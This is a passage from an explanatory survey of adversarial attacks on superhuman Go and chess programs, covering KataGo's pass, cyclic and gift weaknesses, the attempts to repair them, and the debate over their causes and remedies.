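| Number of puzzles | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| Solution is the search's most visited move | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Median probability of solution, second-to-last layer | 0.262 | 0.469 |
| Median probability of solution, final layer | 0.159 | 0.795 |
| Cross-entropy with search, second-to-last layer | 1.716 | 1.026 |
| Cross-entropy with search, final layer | 2.223 | 0.523 |

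In forgotten puzzles, the search almost always finds the solution and the network plays something else, so the network has failed to copy the search. Because the researchers selected puzzles that the network gets wrong, the table doesn't show how common such failures are in normal play.

The final layer reduces the cross-entropy by 0.503 on solved puzzles and raises it by 0.507 on forgotten ones. Sandmann and colleagues think the puzzle positions themselves most likely never occurred in training. But if training used a mixture of positions like these two kinds of puzzle, the final layer would lower the average loss as long as slightly more than half were like the solved ones. A preference for safe moves can agree with the search in most training positions, and training will then strengthen it even though it gives the wrong answer in some others.

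In this way, a shortcut can make a network faithful on average but unfaithful in particular cases. Training on more positions of the usual kind might not correct this, because the shortcut works on those positions.

During play, search can repair most of these errors. The full program solved 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when limited to searching eight positions, and 99.1% when limited to 2,048. A distilled network that runs without search keeps the errors. The training targets produced by search also missed the solution in 49 of the forgotten puzzles, although Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in all of them. In most of these, the value network rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search rarely visited it.

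## Programs trained to defeat superhuman Go systems

The puzzles Leela forgot came from an existing collection of chess problems. Such collections may all miss blind spots that only a very unusual opponent can reach, so researchers look for these blind spots by training a second program to beat the first. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) did this with the Go program KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The program they trained won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than any human player, but lost to a novice.

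### KataGo

David Wu released the open-source Go program KataGo in 2019, and professional players use it for practice and analysis. It trains much as AlphaZero does, but its network has extra outputs, such as a prediction of who will own each point at the end of the game. These outputs speed up training but aren't used to choose moves. Wu also gave the network some hand-coded inputs, including liberty counts and which stones a ladder can capture.

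Wang and colleagues mainly attacked the strongest version of KataGo that had a reliable rating at the time. It had trained on about 57 million self-play games, which took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100 graphics processor. To estimate its strength, they compared it through a chain of matches with ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 games against four top-30 professionals. On the rating scale they used, the best human player had 3,845 points.

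| KataGo's search per move | Estimated rating | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,738 | Weak professional |
| 8 visits | 3,063 | Top 500 in the world |
| 512 visits | 4,500 | More than 600 points above the best player |

By the same estimate, KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128 visits. Its results on an online Go server also suggest that the network without search plays at about the level of a top-100 European player.

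### Training against a frozen victim

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position and read its outputs, but they did not use its internal parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. KataGo stayed fixed throughout, so it could not adapt to the attack.

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary on games against a frozen victim, a method they call victim-play, whereas in ordinary self-play both players improve together. They used only positions where it was the adversary's turn, because training on the victim's moves would have taught the adversary to imitate KataGo.

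The adversary's search also needed a change. A normal search uses one network to choose moves for both sides, which gives misleading results when the opponent plays differently. The modified search, Adversarial MCTS, treats the two players separately:

- On the adversary's turn, it picks the move with the highest selection score, as usual, with priors and values from the adversary's network.
- On the victim's turn, it draws a move at random according to the probabilities from the victim's policy network.

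Only the adversary's own positions and finished games count towards the averages, so the search favours moves that work against this particular victim. Suppose a trap fails against one obvious reply, and KataGo's policy gives that reply a probability of 0.01. Adversarial MCTS draws the reply about once in 100 tries, so the trap keeps a high value, whereas an ordinary search by a good network would soon find the reply and reject the trap.

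This version models KataGo as if it played without search. A more accurate version runs a full search for KataGo whenever it is KataGo's turn, but that multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. If the adversary makes 600 visits and KataGo makes 4,096, one adversary move could take about 2.5 million visits. Wang and colleagues used the faster version for training and for most of their tests.

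The adversary started from random parameters, and its network was much smaller than KataGo's, needing about one forty-eighth of the computation per position. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the final KataGo, so training followed a curriculum. The adversary first played an early version of KataGo and moved on to a later one whenever its win rate passed 50%. For the second attack described below, the curriculum then increased the final version's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

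### The pass attack

The first adversary trained only against versions of KataGo without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU days, 0.13% of the computation that went into KataGo. It then won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the final version of KataGo, also playing without search.

The adversary beat KataGo without playing good Go. It secured one corner of the board and scattered stones through the area that KataGo controlled. A human player would regard those stones as dead, but under a version of Tromp-Taylor scoring they counted as alive, so KataGo got no territory from the empty points around them until it captured them. KataGo passed before capturing them. The adversary then passed too and won with the points from its corner.

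KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move on the board, its value output always gave it a winning chance above 99.5%, and it predicted an average lead of about 135 points. But it was one pass away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results of these games almost perfectly, so the positions are not inherently hard for a network to evaluate.

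A very short search removes most of the problem. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the standard adversary, although it still lost 88% when the adversary modelled KataGo's search exactly. At 32 visits, neither version of the attack worked. Two passes end the game, so even a short search can reach a finished position, where the rules give the correct result. KataGo's training searches were much longer, with full searches of 600 to 1,500 visits. In these positions, then, the network had failed to learn the moves its own search would have chosen.

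Wang and colleagues patched KataGo by forbidding it to pass until its only remaining moves were inside its own completely secure territory. The pass adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits each.

The patch created a small weakness of its own. In positions known as seki, whoever plays first in a shared area loses stones there, so passing is the right move. One experimental adversary learned to set up such positions. It beat the patched KataGo consistently but lost to the original, which could pass.

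### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched victim, the adversary found a different attack, which also worked against the unpatched version. The adversary places a small group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a ring-shaped chain, then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo does not defend the ring in time, and the capture is usually large enough to decide the game.

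The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

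The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so their 95% intervals are wide: about 69% to 91% and 58% to 84%. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which is too slow for ordinary play.

The games are rarely close. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's website, shows sample games at ten million visits that the adversary won by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost by 127.5 and 282.5 points. The adversary gives up most of the board to build the trap, so it either captures the ring or loses badly.

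Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, though it played fewer than 2% as many games. Each game took a lot of computation because the victim had to search. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against the patched victim at 4,096 visits.

The adversary does not win by looking further ahead. Raising its search above 600 visits did not improve its results, and at the most extreme setting KataGo searched more than 16,000 times as much as the adversary. Strange play alone is not enough to confuse KataGo either. The researchers tried simple scripts that, for example, played random moves near the edge or mirrored the opponent's moves. The edge script won 45% of its games as White against the original network without search, but no script did well against the patched version or against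 KataGo with at least 4 visits.

### A game from beginning to end

An expert Go player on the team analysed a typical game, in which the adversary played White against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. The adversary opened poorly, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board that was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it mostly played near the edges and left the centre to KataGo.

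From move 74, the adversary used the apparently dead stones to help surround KataGo's. Over more than 100 moves, it led KataGo into building an isolated chain that looped round and joined itself, and slowly surrounded that chain. KataGo had its last chance at move 189, when one straightforward move would have saved the chain and kept a huge lead. The expert judged that even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found it. KataGo played elsewhere, and after another 109 moves it had still not recovered.

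In most games of this kind, KataGo's predicted chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change more gradually and are less extreme. Because KataGo's prediction is wrong for a long stretch of the game, nothing directs its search toward moves that would prevent the capture.

In all ten of the adversary's losses that the expert examined, the adversary had built a ring or come within one stone of it. In four of them it could have captured the ring but did not, sometimes because its model of KataGo had no search and so did not predict KataGo's defence. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but usually with moves that a player with a large lead might make anyway, so these escapes are weak evidence that KataGo detected the threat.

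### Why more search corrects the error so slowly

More search helps KataGo find winning moves. The expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000.

These games came from an earlier adversary, which had trained against KataGo searching with at most 256 visits. The researchers also took five positions from games in which the final adversary had beaten KataGo at one million visits per move. Even with one billion visits in each position, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

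The search is slow to correct the error because it takes both its priors and its values from the network that made it. If the value network rates a doomed ring as safe, it tends to do so in every position where the ring is still on the board, so averaging over those positions does not help. The search has to reach the capture, or a position close enough for the network to recognise that the ring will be captured.

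A low prior can keep the search from getting there. The following numbers are an illustration and not KataGo's settings. Suppose that, at some point in KataGo's search, one move would expose the danger, and that the network gives it a prior of 0.001. Another move, the favourite, has a prior of 0.999. The search starts with the assumption that the refuting move is worth 0.1 less than the favourite, and c is 1.5. Under AlphaZero's selection rule, the refuting move gets its first visit when

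0.0015 · √N > 0.1 + 1.4985 · √N / (1 + N)

where N is the number of simulations that have already passed through the position. This happens after about 6,300 simulations. With 4,096 visits, the search would never look at the move at all.

One visit is enough only if the value network recognises the danger straight away. If it still rates the move 0.1 below the favourite, the second visit comes after about 21,600 simulations. From then on, the number of visits grows roughly with the square root of N:

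| Simulations | Visits to the refuting move |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 million | 14 |
| 10 million | 47 |
| 1 billion | 474 |

A hundred times as many simulations therefore give the refuting move only about ten times as many visits. The problem gets worse if the refutation needs two such moves. Suppose the second move, which follows a forced reply, also has a prior of 0.001 and the same gap in value. The search must then visit the first move about 6,300 times before it tries the second, which takes roughly 176 billion simulations.

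KataGo uses different constants and a separate formula for the starting value of untried moves, and the real priors in cyclic positions may be higher. But the example shows how a search can make a billion visits and still hardly examine the decisive line.

The adversary's training exploited this. Wang and colleagues compared 25 of its wins against low-search victims with 25 wins against KataGo at ten million visits, and counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself. The average was 6.4 moves in the low-search games and 8.4 in the others. Six of the low-search games had traps only three moves deep. KataGo solved five of these positions with 500,000 visits and the sixth with 2.5 million.

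The fall in the adversary's win rate from 97% to 72% is only a rough measure of how much search improves KataGo's judgement. The adversary modelled KataGo as if it did not search, and that model becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. In one set of tests, an earlier adversary won every game when it modelled KataGo's search exactly, but lost some when it left the search out of its model. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues ran the ten-million-visit search on 1,024 parallel threads, which makes it somewhat weaker than a sequential search with the same number of visits.

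The cyclic attack therefore exposes a different kind of failure from the pass attack. KataGo lost 97.3% of its games to the cyclic attack with 4,096 visits per move, more than twice as many as in its longest training searches. In the decisive positions, a search of the length used in training would usually have given the network a wrong move to copy, so even a perfect copy of that search would have lost. During training, search seldom corrected the network's mistake about rings, whereas it would have avoided the premature pass.

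### An earlier attack on AlphaZero

At about the same time, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, attacked a replica of AlphaZero with a similar method. They wanted to measure exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation. Once one player's policy is fixed, the game becomes a single-player problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning can look for the best response. Any opponent it finds gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the true best response does at least as well.

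The cyclic attack gives such a bound for KataGo. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the adversary plays each colour equally often, perfect play by both sides would average 0. An adversary that wins a share w of its games averages 2w − 1, so a 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits means that KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

Timbers and colleagues first tested their method in small card and board games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. Against players close to an equilibrium strategy, the method found 94.9% to 99.9% of the true exploitability.

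Two versions of AlphaZero for Go, each using 800 simulations per move, differed in how their value networks were trained. One learned from the results of finished games, as in the original AlphaZero, and the other from estimates 25 steps later in the game. The original version won 23% of its games against the other, which makes it about 207 Elo weaker. Yet an adversary trained against it won only about 20% of its games, compared with 40% against the stronger version. A developer who chose between the two by playing strength would have picked the more exploitable one, though a single pair of programs cannot establish a general pattern.

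Those adversaries trained without a curriculum. When Timbers and colleagues started with a victim that used one simulation and raised this in stages to 800, the adversary's win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against it with 800 simulations. Their three estimates of this replica's strength range from the level of the top 300 human players to slightly above the best. The attack on KataGo beat a much more clearly superhuman victim.

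### Other programs and human players

Separate teams trained the Go programs Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo using AlphaZero's general method. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Both programs used enough search to be superhuman, with up to 40,000 visits per move for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also handicapped because its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than its actual opponent's.

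Human players transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a public server, a KataGo program that its owner ran independently. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would expect to beat anyone. He used the same strategy to beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

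Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The adversary's low win rates in the automatic tests therefore reflect how closely it had fitted its play to KataGo, and they understate how many programs share the weakness. The weakness also remained after KataGo's first repairs. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new cyclic adversaries that beat later versions of KataGo.

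The adversary itself is a very weak player. *Human games*, a page on the team's website, shows Tony Wang, a novice, beating it. He won two published games by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public server and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is beginner level. Its search modelled these human opponents as KataGo, which put it at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of them would have helped much, because the attack transfers poorly even between some versions of KataGo.

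The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary, which is the kind of cycle that undermines self-play. Progress within KataGo's own training was not transitive either. The adversary that won every game against the final network, when that network played without search, did poorly against a very early version of KataGo. The team's expert suspects that the early version did not understand the danger any better than the final one. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when ahead, as human beginners do, and some happened to save its stones.

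### Two objections

Some critics argued that the pass attack exploits a scoring rule rather than a misunderstanding of Go. Human players would have agreed that the adversary's scattered stones were dead, and KataGo would have won. In one version of this objection, KataGo passed early because its developer had designed it to be polite to human opponents, but Wang and colleagues had switched off the features responsible for this. KataGo had also trained under the rules they used, in a few per cent of its games, or perhaps 10–20% counting nearly identical rules. The network receives the rules as part of its input, so it had the information it needed to play correctly.

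KataGo therefore made a real error under the rules it was playing by, but, as the objection holds, this error reveals little about how well it judges which stones are alive or dead. Tony Wang replied at the time that the team was already working on attacks that did not depend on technicalities of the rules. The objection does not apply to the cyclic attack, which wins by capturing stones. The researchers confirmed that the cyclic adversary won none of its games through a premature pass, and Pelrine's opponents on the public server lost under ordinary playing conditions.

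Another objection accepts that the attack works but denies that the programs it beat were ever superhuman. The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues this on the grounds that strong human players can beat the best programs. It acknowledges two initial assumptions that proved wrong: that the adversary must be a strong Go player, and that no human could repeat its feats.

The disagreement is largely about what "superhuman" means. KataGo was not superhuman if the word means beating every human, whatever strategy they use. The ratings given above cannot settle the matter, because they are based on the assumption that strength is transitive, which the attack shows to be false. There is strong evidence that KataGo was superhuman in the narrower sense of beating the best humans when they play normal Go. Professionals had used it for about three years before the attack, and Wang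 and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness in that time.

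## Attempts to repair the weakness and what they reveal about its cause

Attempts to repair KataGo also test explanations for why it misjudges rings of stones. More examples should help if it has seen too few rings, and another type of neural network should do better if the current type is at fault. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues tested both explanations, and also trained KataGo and its adversary against each other for nine rounds. The repaired programs almost always beat the original cyclic adversary, but newly trained adversaries defeated each of them.

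One of their standards is that a robust program should never lose a game that an ordinary skilled player could have saved by taking over at the right moment. None of the repaired programs met it. In the cyclic games, an amateur could almost always save the ring by capturing the adversary's stones inside it first.

### A counting rule that fails on rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer computes a point's activations mainly from that point and its immediate neighbours. Information about a distant liberty therefore has to pass through many layers to travel along a chain. Wu suspects that the network counts liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding the liberties next to each one.

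Suppose a chain of 20 stones has three liberties and is in a capturing race with an enemy group that has five. If the chain is a line, a count of its liberties that starts at one end reaches the other after about 20 layers and is correctly three. If the chain is a ring, the count returns to its starting point after 20 layers and goes around again, counting the same liberties each time, so it reaches six after 40 layers and nine after 60. The network would then predict that the ring will win a race it is about to lose.

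Counting liberties correctly requires a record of which ones the total already includes. Wu compares leaving out this record to a common programming mistake. A program that explores a network of connected points without such a record works on branching shapes but goes wrong on loops.

Training rarely rewards the network for learning the harder method. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, and a few layers can recognise them. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he adds that the ring is often alive in such games, so the wrong method still gives the right answer.

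The essay's author doubted that this was the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, so under his proposal KataGo should solve them. He had also edited many of the positions that KataGo misjudged, and the error disappeared when he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded.

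These comparisons show that the ring matters, but not how the network counts. Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general explanation but had no direct confirmation of the counting method. In the same discussion, a researcher who had studied the policy network of Leela Zero, another Go program, said that a group looking into liberty counting "didn't get very far".

### Training on hand-made positions

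If the weakness comes from the rarity of rings in self-play, the simplest repair is to add more of them. In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-made positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found more examples. After two months, Wu reported large changes in the network's move probabilities and value estimates for many of these positions.

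The special games still supplied many examples in total. KataGo generated about 872 million training positions between the last network before this change and the December 2023 network. If the special games contributed positions in proportion to their number, they supplied about 0.7 million if they made up 0.08% of games, or about 2.6 million if they made up 0.3%.

The December 2023 network never lost to the original cyclic adversary. But retraining the adversary against the updated networks restored much of its success. Wang and colleagues did this for the network of May 2023, and Tseng and colleagues for the two later ones:

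| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, relative to KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

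The last column includes the compute used to train the earlier adversaries that these adversaries started from. Someone who already had the earlier adversary would need much less to attack the May 2024 network, since the retraining took 293 GPU days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train that network.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 network to the training data. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary, which uses no ring, lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits, after previously winning 91% at that setting. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that makes a larger, oblong ring.

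That adversary also beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, more than the 27% won by the adversary trained against that network. So the network was already weak to larger rings before the February update, and the earlier adversary had converged on a different variant.

The repair did make attacks harder. The original adversary won 97% of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network won less often and built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the network's extra training left fewer shapes that worked against it.

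KataGo improved when it saw more rings, which supports the idea that their rarity contributed to the weakness. But it learned narrowly and failed again when the ring was larger or the stones inside formed a new pattern. A network that had learned to count liberties correctly around any loop should not fail in these cases.

Wu gives a reason for this in a comment under *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its repair experiments. Fights involving rings vary in many ways at once. The ring may have a large eye, a small one or none, the group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and either side may also be racing against a third group. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces them constantly. KataGo seems to apply too little of what it learns from ordinary fights to fights involving rings.

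A person can transfer this knowledge more easily. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten KataGo with the original attack, also learned the new ones from game records. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the team's website, he used a larger ring to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The attack trained against that network took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. It worked when he disguised the decisive threat as an ordinary, valuable capture elsewhere on the chain.

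### The gift attack

The gift attack depends on a rule called superko, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. It works as follows:

1. The adversary prepares a dead group that would live if it gained one more eye.
2. KataGo, for no good reason, plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones.
3. The adversary captures them. KataGo could normally take one stone back, but doing so here would repeat an earlier position, so superko forbids it.
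4. The adversary uses its next move to complete the eye and save its group.

In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It revived a dead group with a gift at move 344, then lost the game with a second gift on the other side of the board at move 366.

KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when he changes the version of the rule. Shapes like this one are fairly common in ordinary games, where the stones are usually played in a different order and superko makes no difference. Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from those harmless cases.

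Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge the positions that the gift adversary exploits, which suggests that training on rings did not create this weakness. The adversary won no games against the 2022 network, probably because it had learned to steer only one particular network into those positions.

Search repairs this weakness much more easily than the cyclic one. The policy and value networks both overlook a sequence of only two or three moves, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo with one visit per move, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits.

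Because the gift attack involves no ring, a faulty method of counting around loops can't explain it. Both attacks fit a more general explanation, in which the network learns a simple rule that works in nearly all its training positions and keeps using it in the few where it fails. Such a rule can fail even in a common shape. KataGo had trained on the gift shape many times, but very rarely in a game where superko changed the result.

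### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only the variants that someone has already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. Each round had two stages:

1. Retrain KataGo, playing 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until it stops improving against that adversary.
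2. Retrain the adversary against the new KataGo.

KataGo learned each defence quickly. At 256 visits per move, it soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, although it rarely reached 100%. The repair slightly reduced its general strength. After nine rounds, it was 107 Elo weaker than the 2022 version at 4,096 visits per move, but still far above human level.

Tseng and colleagues tested the final version of KataGo against the last adversary from this process and against two they trained separately, which never played the intermediate versions. One of these two started from an early stage of the original adversary, before it used rings, and the other from the finished cyclic adversary.

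| Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Training compute, relative to KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the nine rounds | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Trained separately from the early stage | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Trained separately from the cyclic adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

The 26% figure covers the original adversary and all nine rounds of adversary training. KataGo's total includes its training before 2022 and the compute used for the adversaries it practised against. The ninth round of attack alone took 1,005 GPU days, about 3.6% of KataGo's total.

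The adversary that started before the use of rings still ended up using one. It leaves many of its own stones one move from capture and gets KataGo to build a long ring with gaps. When the adversary threatens to cut through a gap, KataGo connects the two sides instead of capturing one of the exposed stones. The adversary then captures the entire ring.

Both separately trained adversaries almost always lost at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds made KataGo harder to attack when it searches more. But the last adversary's results show that KataGo can still lose with much longer searches. Progress in training an adversary is also hard to predict, so a stalled training run does not prove that the victim is secure. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked against long searches.

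Before these experiments, a commenter under the essay had suggested that KataGo might never overcome the attack because it would keep forgetting its defenses. It could learn to defend against rings in one corner, then forget this once the adversary switched to another. The nine rounds are evidence against this explanation. KataGo's training data still contained games from every earlier round, and the final version beat all the earlier adversaries it had trained against. It lost because the adversary kept finding variants that its earlier training did not cover.

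The compute figures support the same conclusion. KataGo's nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU days, compared with 5,114 for the attacks. Learning to resist a known attack takes relatively little compute, but the defence also has to work against attacks that nobody has found yet. To human players, the differences between the attack variants are subtle and hardly affect how to defend against them.

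### A transformer in place of a convolutional network

Wu's account of counting seems to fit convolutional networks especially well, and all the programs known to fail on rings used, or probably used, such networks. But KataGo's network is not purely local. Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that he added components that combine information from the whole board within a single layer. These made the program much stronger but did not prevent the cyclic weakness.

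A transformer is a stronger test because its attention heads can carry information directly between distant parts of the board. Before anyone had run this test, Wu wrote that he had no idea whether a transformer would have less trouble with rings.

Tseng and colleagues replaced the main part of KataGo's network with a 16-layer transformer, keeping the inputs and output layers. They trained it from scratch on its own self-play games, so it could not pick up the weakness from games played by convolutional networks. Its estimated rating was 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move, just below the highest human rating on record, and slightly above that record with 65,536 visits.

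The program also won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence. Early versions of KataGo had the same problem until their training included hand-made positions from that sequence. The transformer's training did not include these positions.

The original cyclic adversary had never trained against a transformer, yet it won 2.5% of its games against the new transformer program at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% when the program used 65,536 visits. Counting all its earlier training, the adversary had used 4.7 times as much computation as the transformer. The result shows that the weakness exists in a transformer, but it is little evidence of how hard the weakness would be to find in one with as much training as KataGo.

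For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network similarly. It was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the weakness that adversary exploited is not peculiar to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training, and grew more vulnerable as their general play improved. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust.

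The transformer still lost to the retrained adversary on a 13×13 board. This is evidence against the objection that 16 layers are too few to follow a large ring, because the transformer should then do much better on small boards, where rings are shorter. Tseng and colleagues also constructed a position on an 11×11 board in which Black is winning and White has a ring. With 512 visits, the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, but only 1.7% when they swapped one stone to break the ring. With 2,048 visits, it judged the original position correctly too, giving White a 6.5% chance.

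These tests show that the weakness can occur without convolutional layers, though the type of network may still affect how severe it is. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that alternating convolutional and transformer layers significantly reduced the cyclic adversary's average success rate from 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues note that this mixed network still makes mistakes in cyclic positions. The network also learned from games played by people and convolutional programs, so the result doesn't show how it would perform if trained on its own games. A much deeper transformer, or a different kind of network, might also do better.

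### Why search did not correct the error

The original attack showed that a search of the length used in training often chooses the wrong move in cyclic positions, so the network does not improve by copying it. Lengthening the training searches did not solve this. KataGo raised its maximum from 1,500 to 2,000 visits per move in March 2023, but the adversary with the larger ring still won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits.

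Self-play results do not correct the error either. A player that evaluates the ring as safe has no reason to fill its liberties, and if the ring survives to the end of the game, the value network learns that it was safe.

Starting some games from cyclic positions can break this pattern. When the capture is only a few moves away, even a short search can find it, and the game then ends with the correct result. The value network can learn to recognise the last stage of the danger, so later searches can detect it a few moves earlier. But this process has to work for each kind of ring that the network treats as different.

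Games against an adversary correct KataGo's mistakes more directly, because the adversary carries out the capture. This helps explain why KataGo needed only 8 to 85 GPU days per round to learn each defence. The training loop can learn to handle rings from games that expose its mistakes, but ordinary self-play rarely produces such games.

Tseng and colleagues also measured how well extra search makes up for what the network has not learned. They gave each repaired program more visits and compared how quickly its win rate rose against an adversary and against a copy of itself whose search was held fixed. The programs needed more additional search to overcome the strongest adversaries than to overcome their own copies. Extra search worked better against the gift adversary and the adversary that leaves its own stones exposed.

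### Which explanations fit the results

The experiments don't confirm Wu's exact counting method. A transformer doesn't have to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour, yet it also fails on rings and recovers when the ring is broken. A broader version of Wu's explanation fits both kinds of network. There may be two rules for judging a group, one that is correct in general and a simpler one that is correct for almost every group in the training data. If both rules fit the data about equally well, training tends to find the simpler one.

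Other simple rules besides counting liberties may also fail on rings. An eye is real if the opponent cannot eventually force its owner to fill it. In the Go Magic interview, Wu describes a rule of thumb that an eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But a chain that loops round can connect the stones on both sides of such an eye and make it real. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon, and Wu had found several years before the attack that Go programs often misjudge it.

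Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because the convolutional and transformer programs both used it. A program that only plays itself may keep avoiding the positions that would correct its mistakes. Programs improved after training on hand-made positions and on games against adversaries, which supports this explanation. However, self-play cannot explain why weaknesses remained after training on so many examples of rings, which is a failure in how the network generalises from the positions it sees.

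The remaining possibility is that deep learning in general produces this kind of error. Image classifiers also make mistakes on inputs designed to fool them, even when they perform very well on ordinary images. But the experiments here do not separate the effects of deep learning from those of self-play. Although the mixed network did not train on its own games, some of its training games came from convolutional programs, which could have passed on the weakness. A clearer test would train similar networks with and without self-play on data containing the same number of rings, then attack all of them with new adversaries.

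The evidence so far suggests that three causes act together: self-play rarely produces the positions that expose the faulty rule, search and game results often confirm it, and the network generalises too little from corrections. Wu says in the interview that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". The network needs examples of many separate cases to learn an idea that a person often understands after a few.

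### Remedies that nobody has fully tested

Since KataGo can learn to resist any fixed attack, training it on enough different attacks might eventually make it robust. The main obstacle is compute. In the nine-round experiment, each new adversary took an average of 568 GPU days to train. Training 73 of them would take as much compute as all the training of the May 2024 network.

Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less computation. One candidate is relaxed adversarial training, which Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger discussed in 2019. The attacker only has to describe a type of situation in which the system would fail, not construct an example. A related method, latent adversarial training, searches for harmful changes to the network's activations instead of harmful inputs. For Go, either method would still have to produce failures similar to those that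 can occur on a real board.

Other proposals change the opponents. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep a population of players and repeatedly train a new one to beat a mixture of the others. The nine rounds partly resembled this because KataGo's training data retained the games of earlier adversaries, but each new adversary was a retrained version of the one before. Since the separately trained adversaries found different kinds of rings, a population with more varied starting points might expose more weaknesses.

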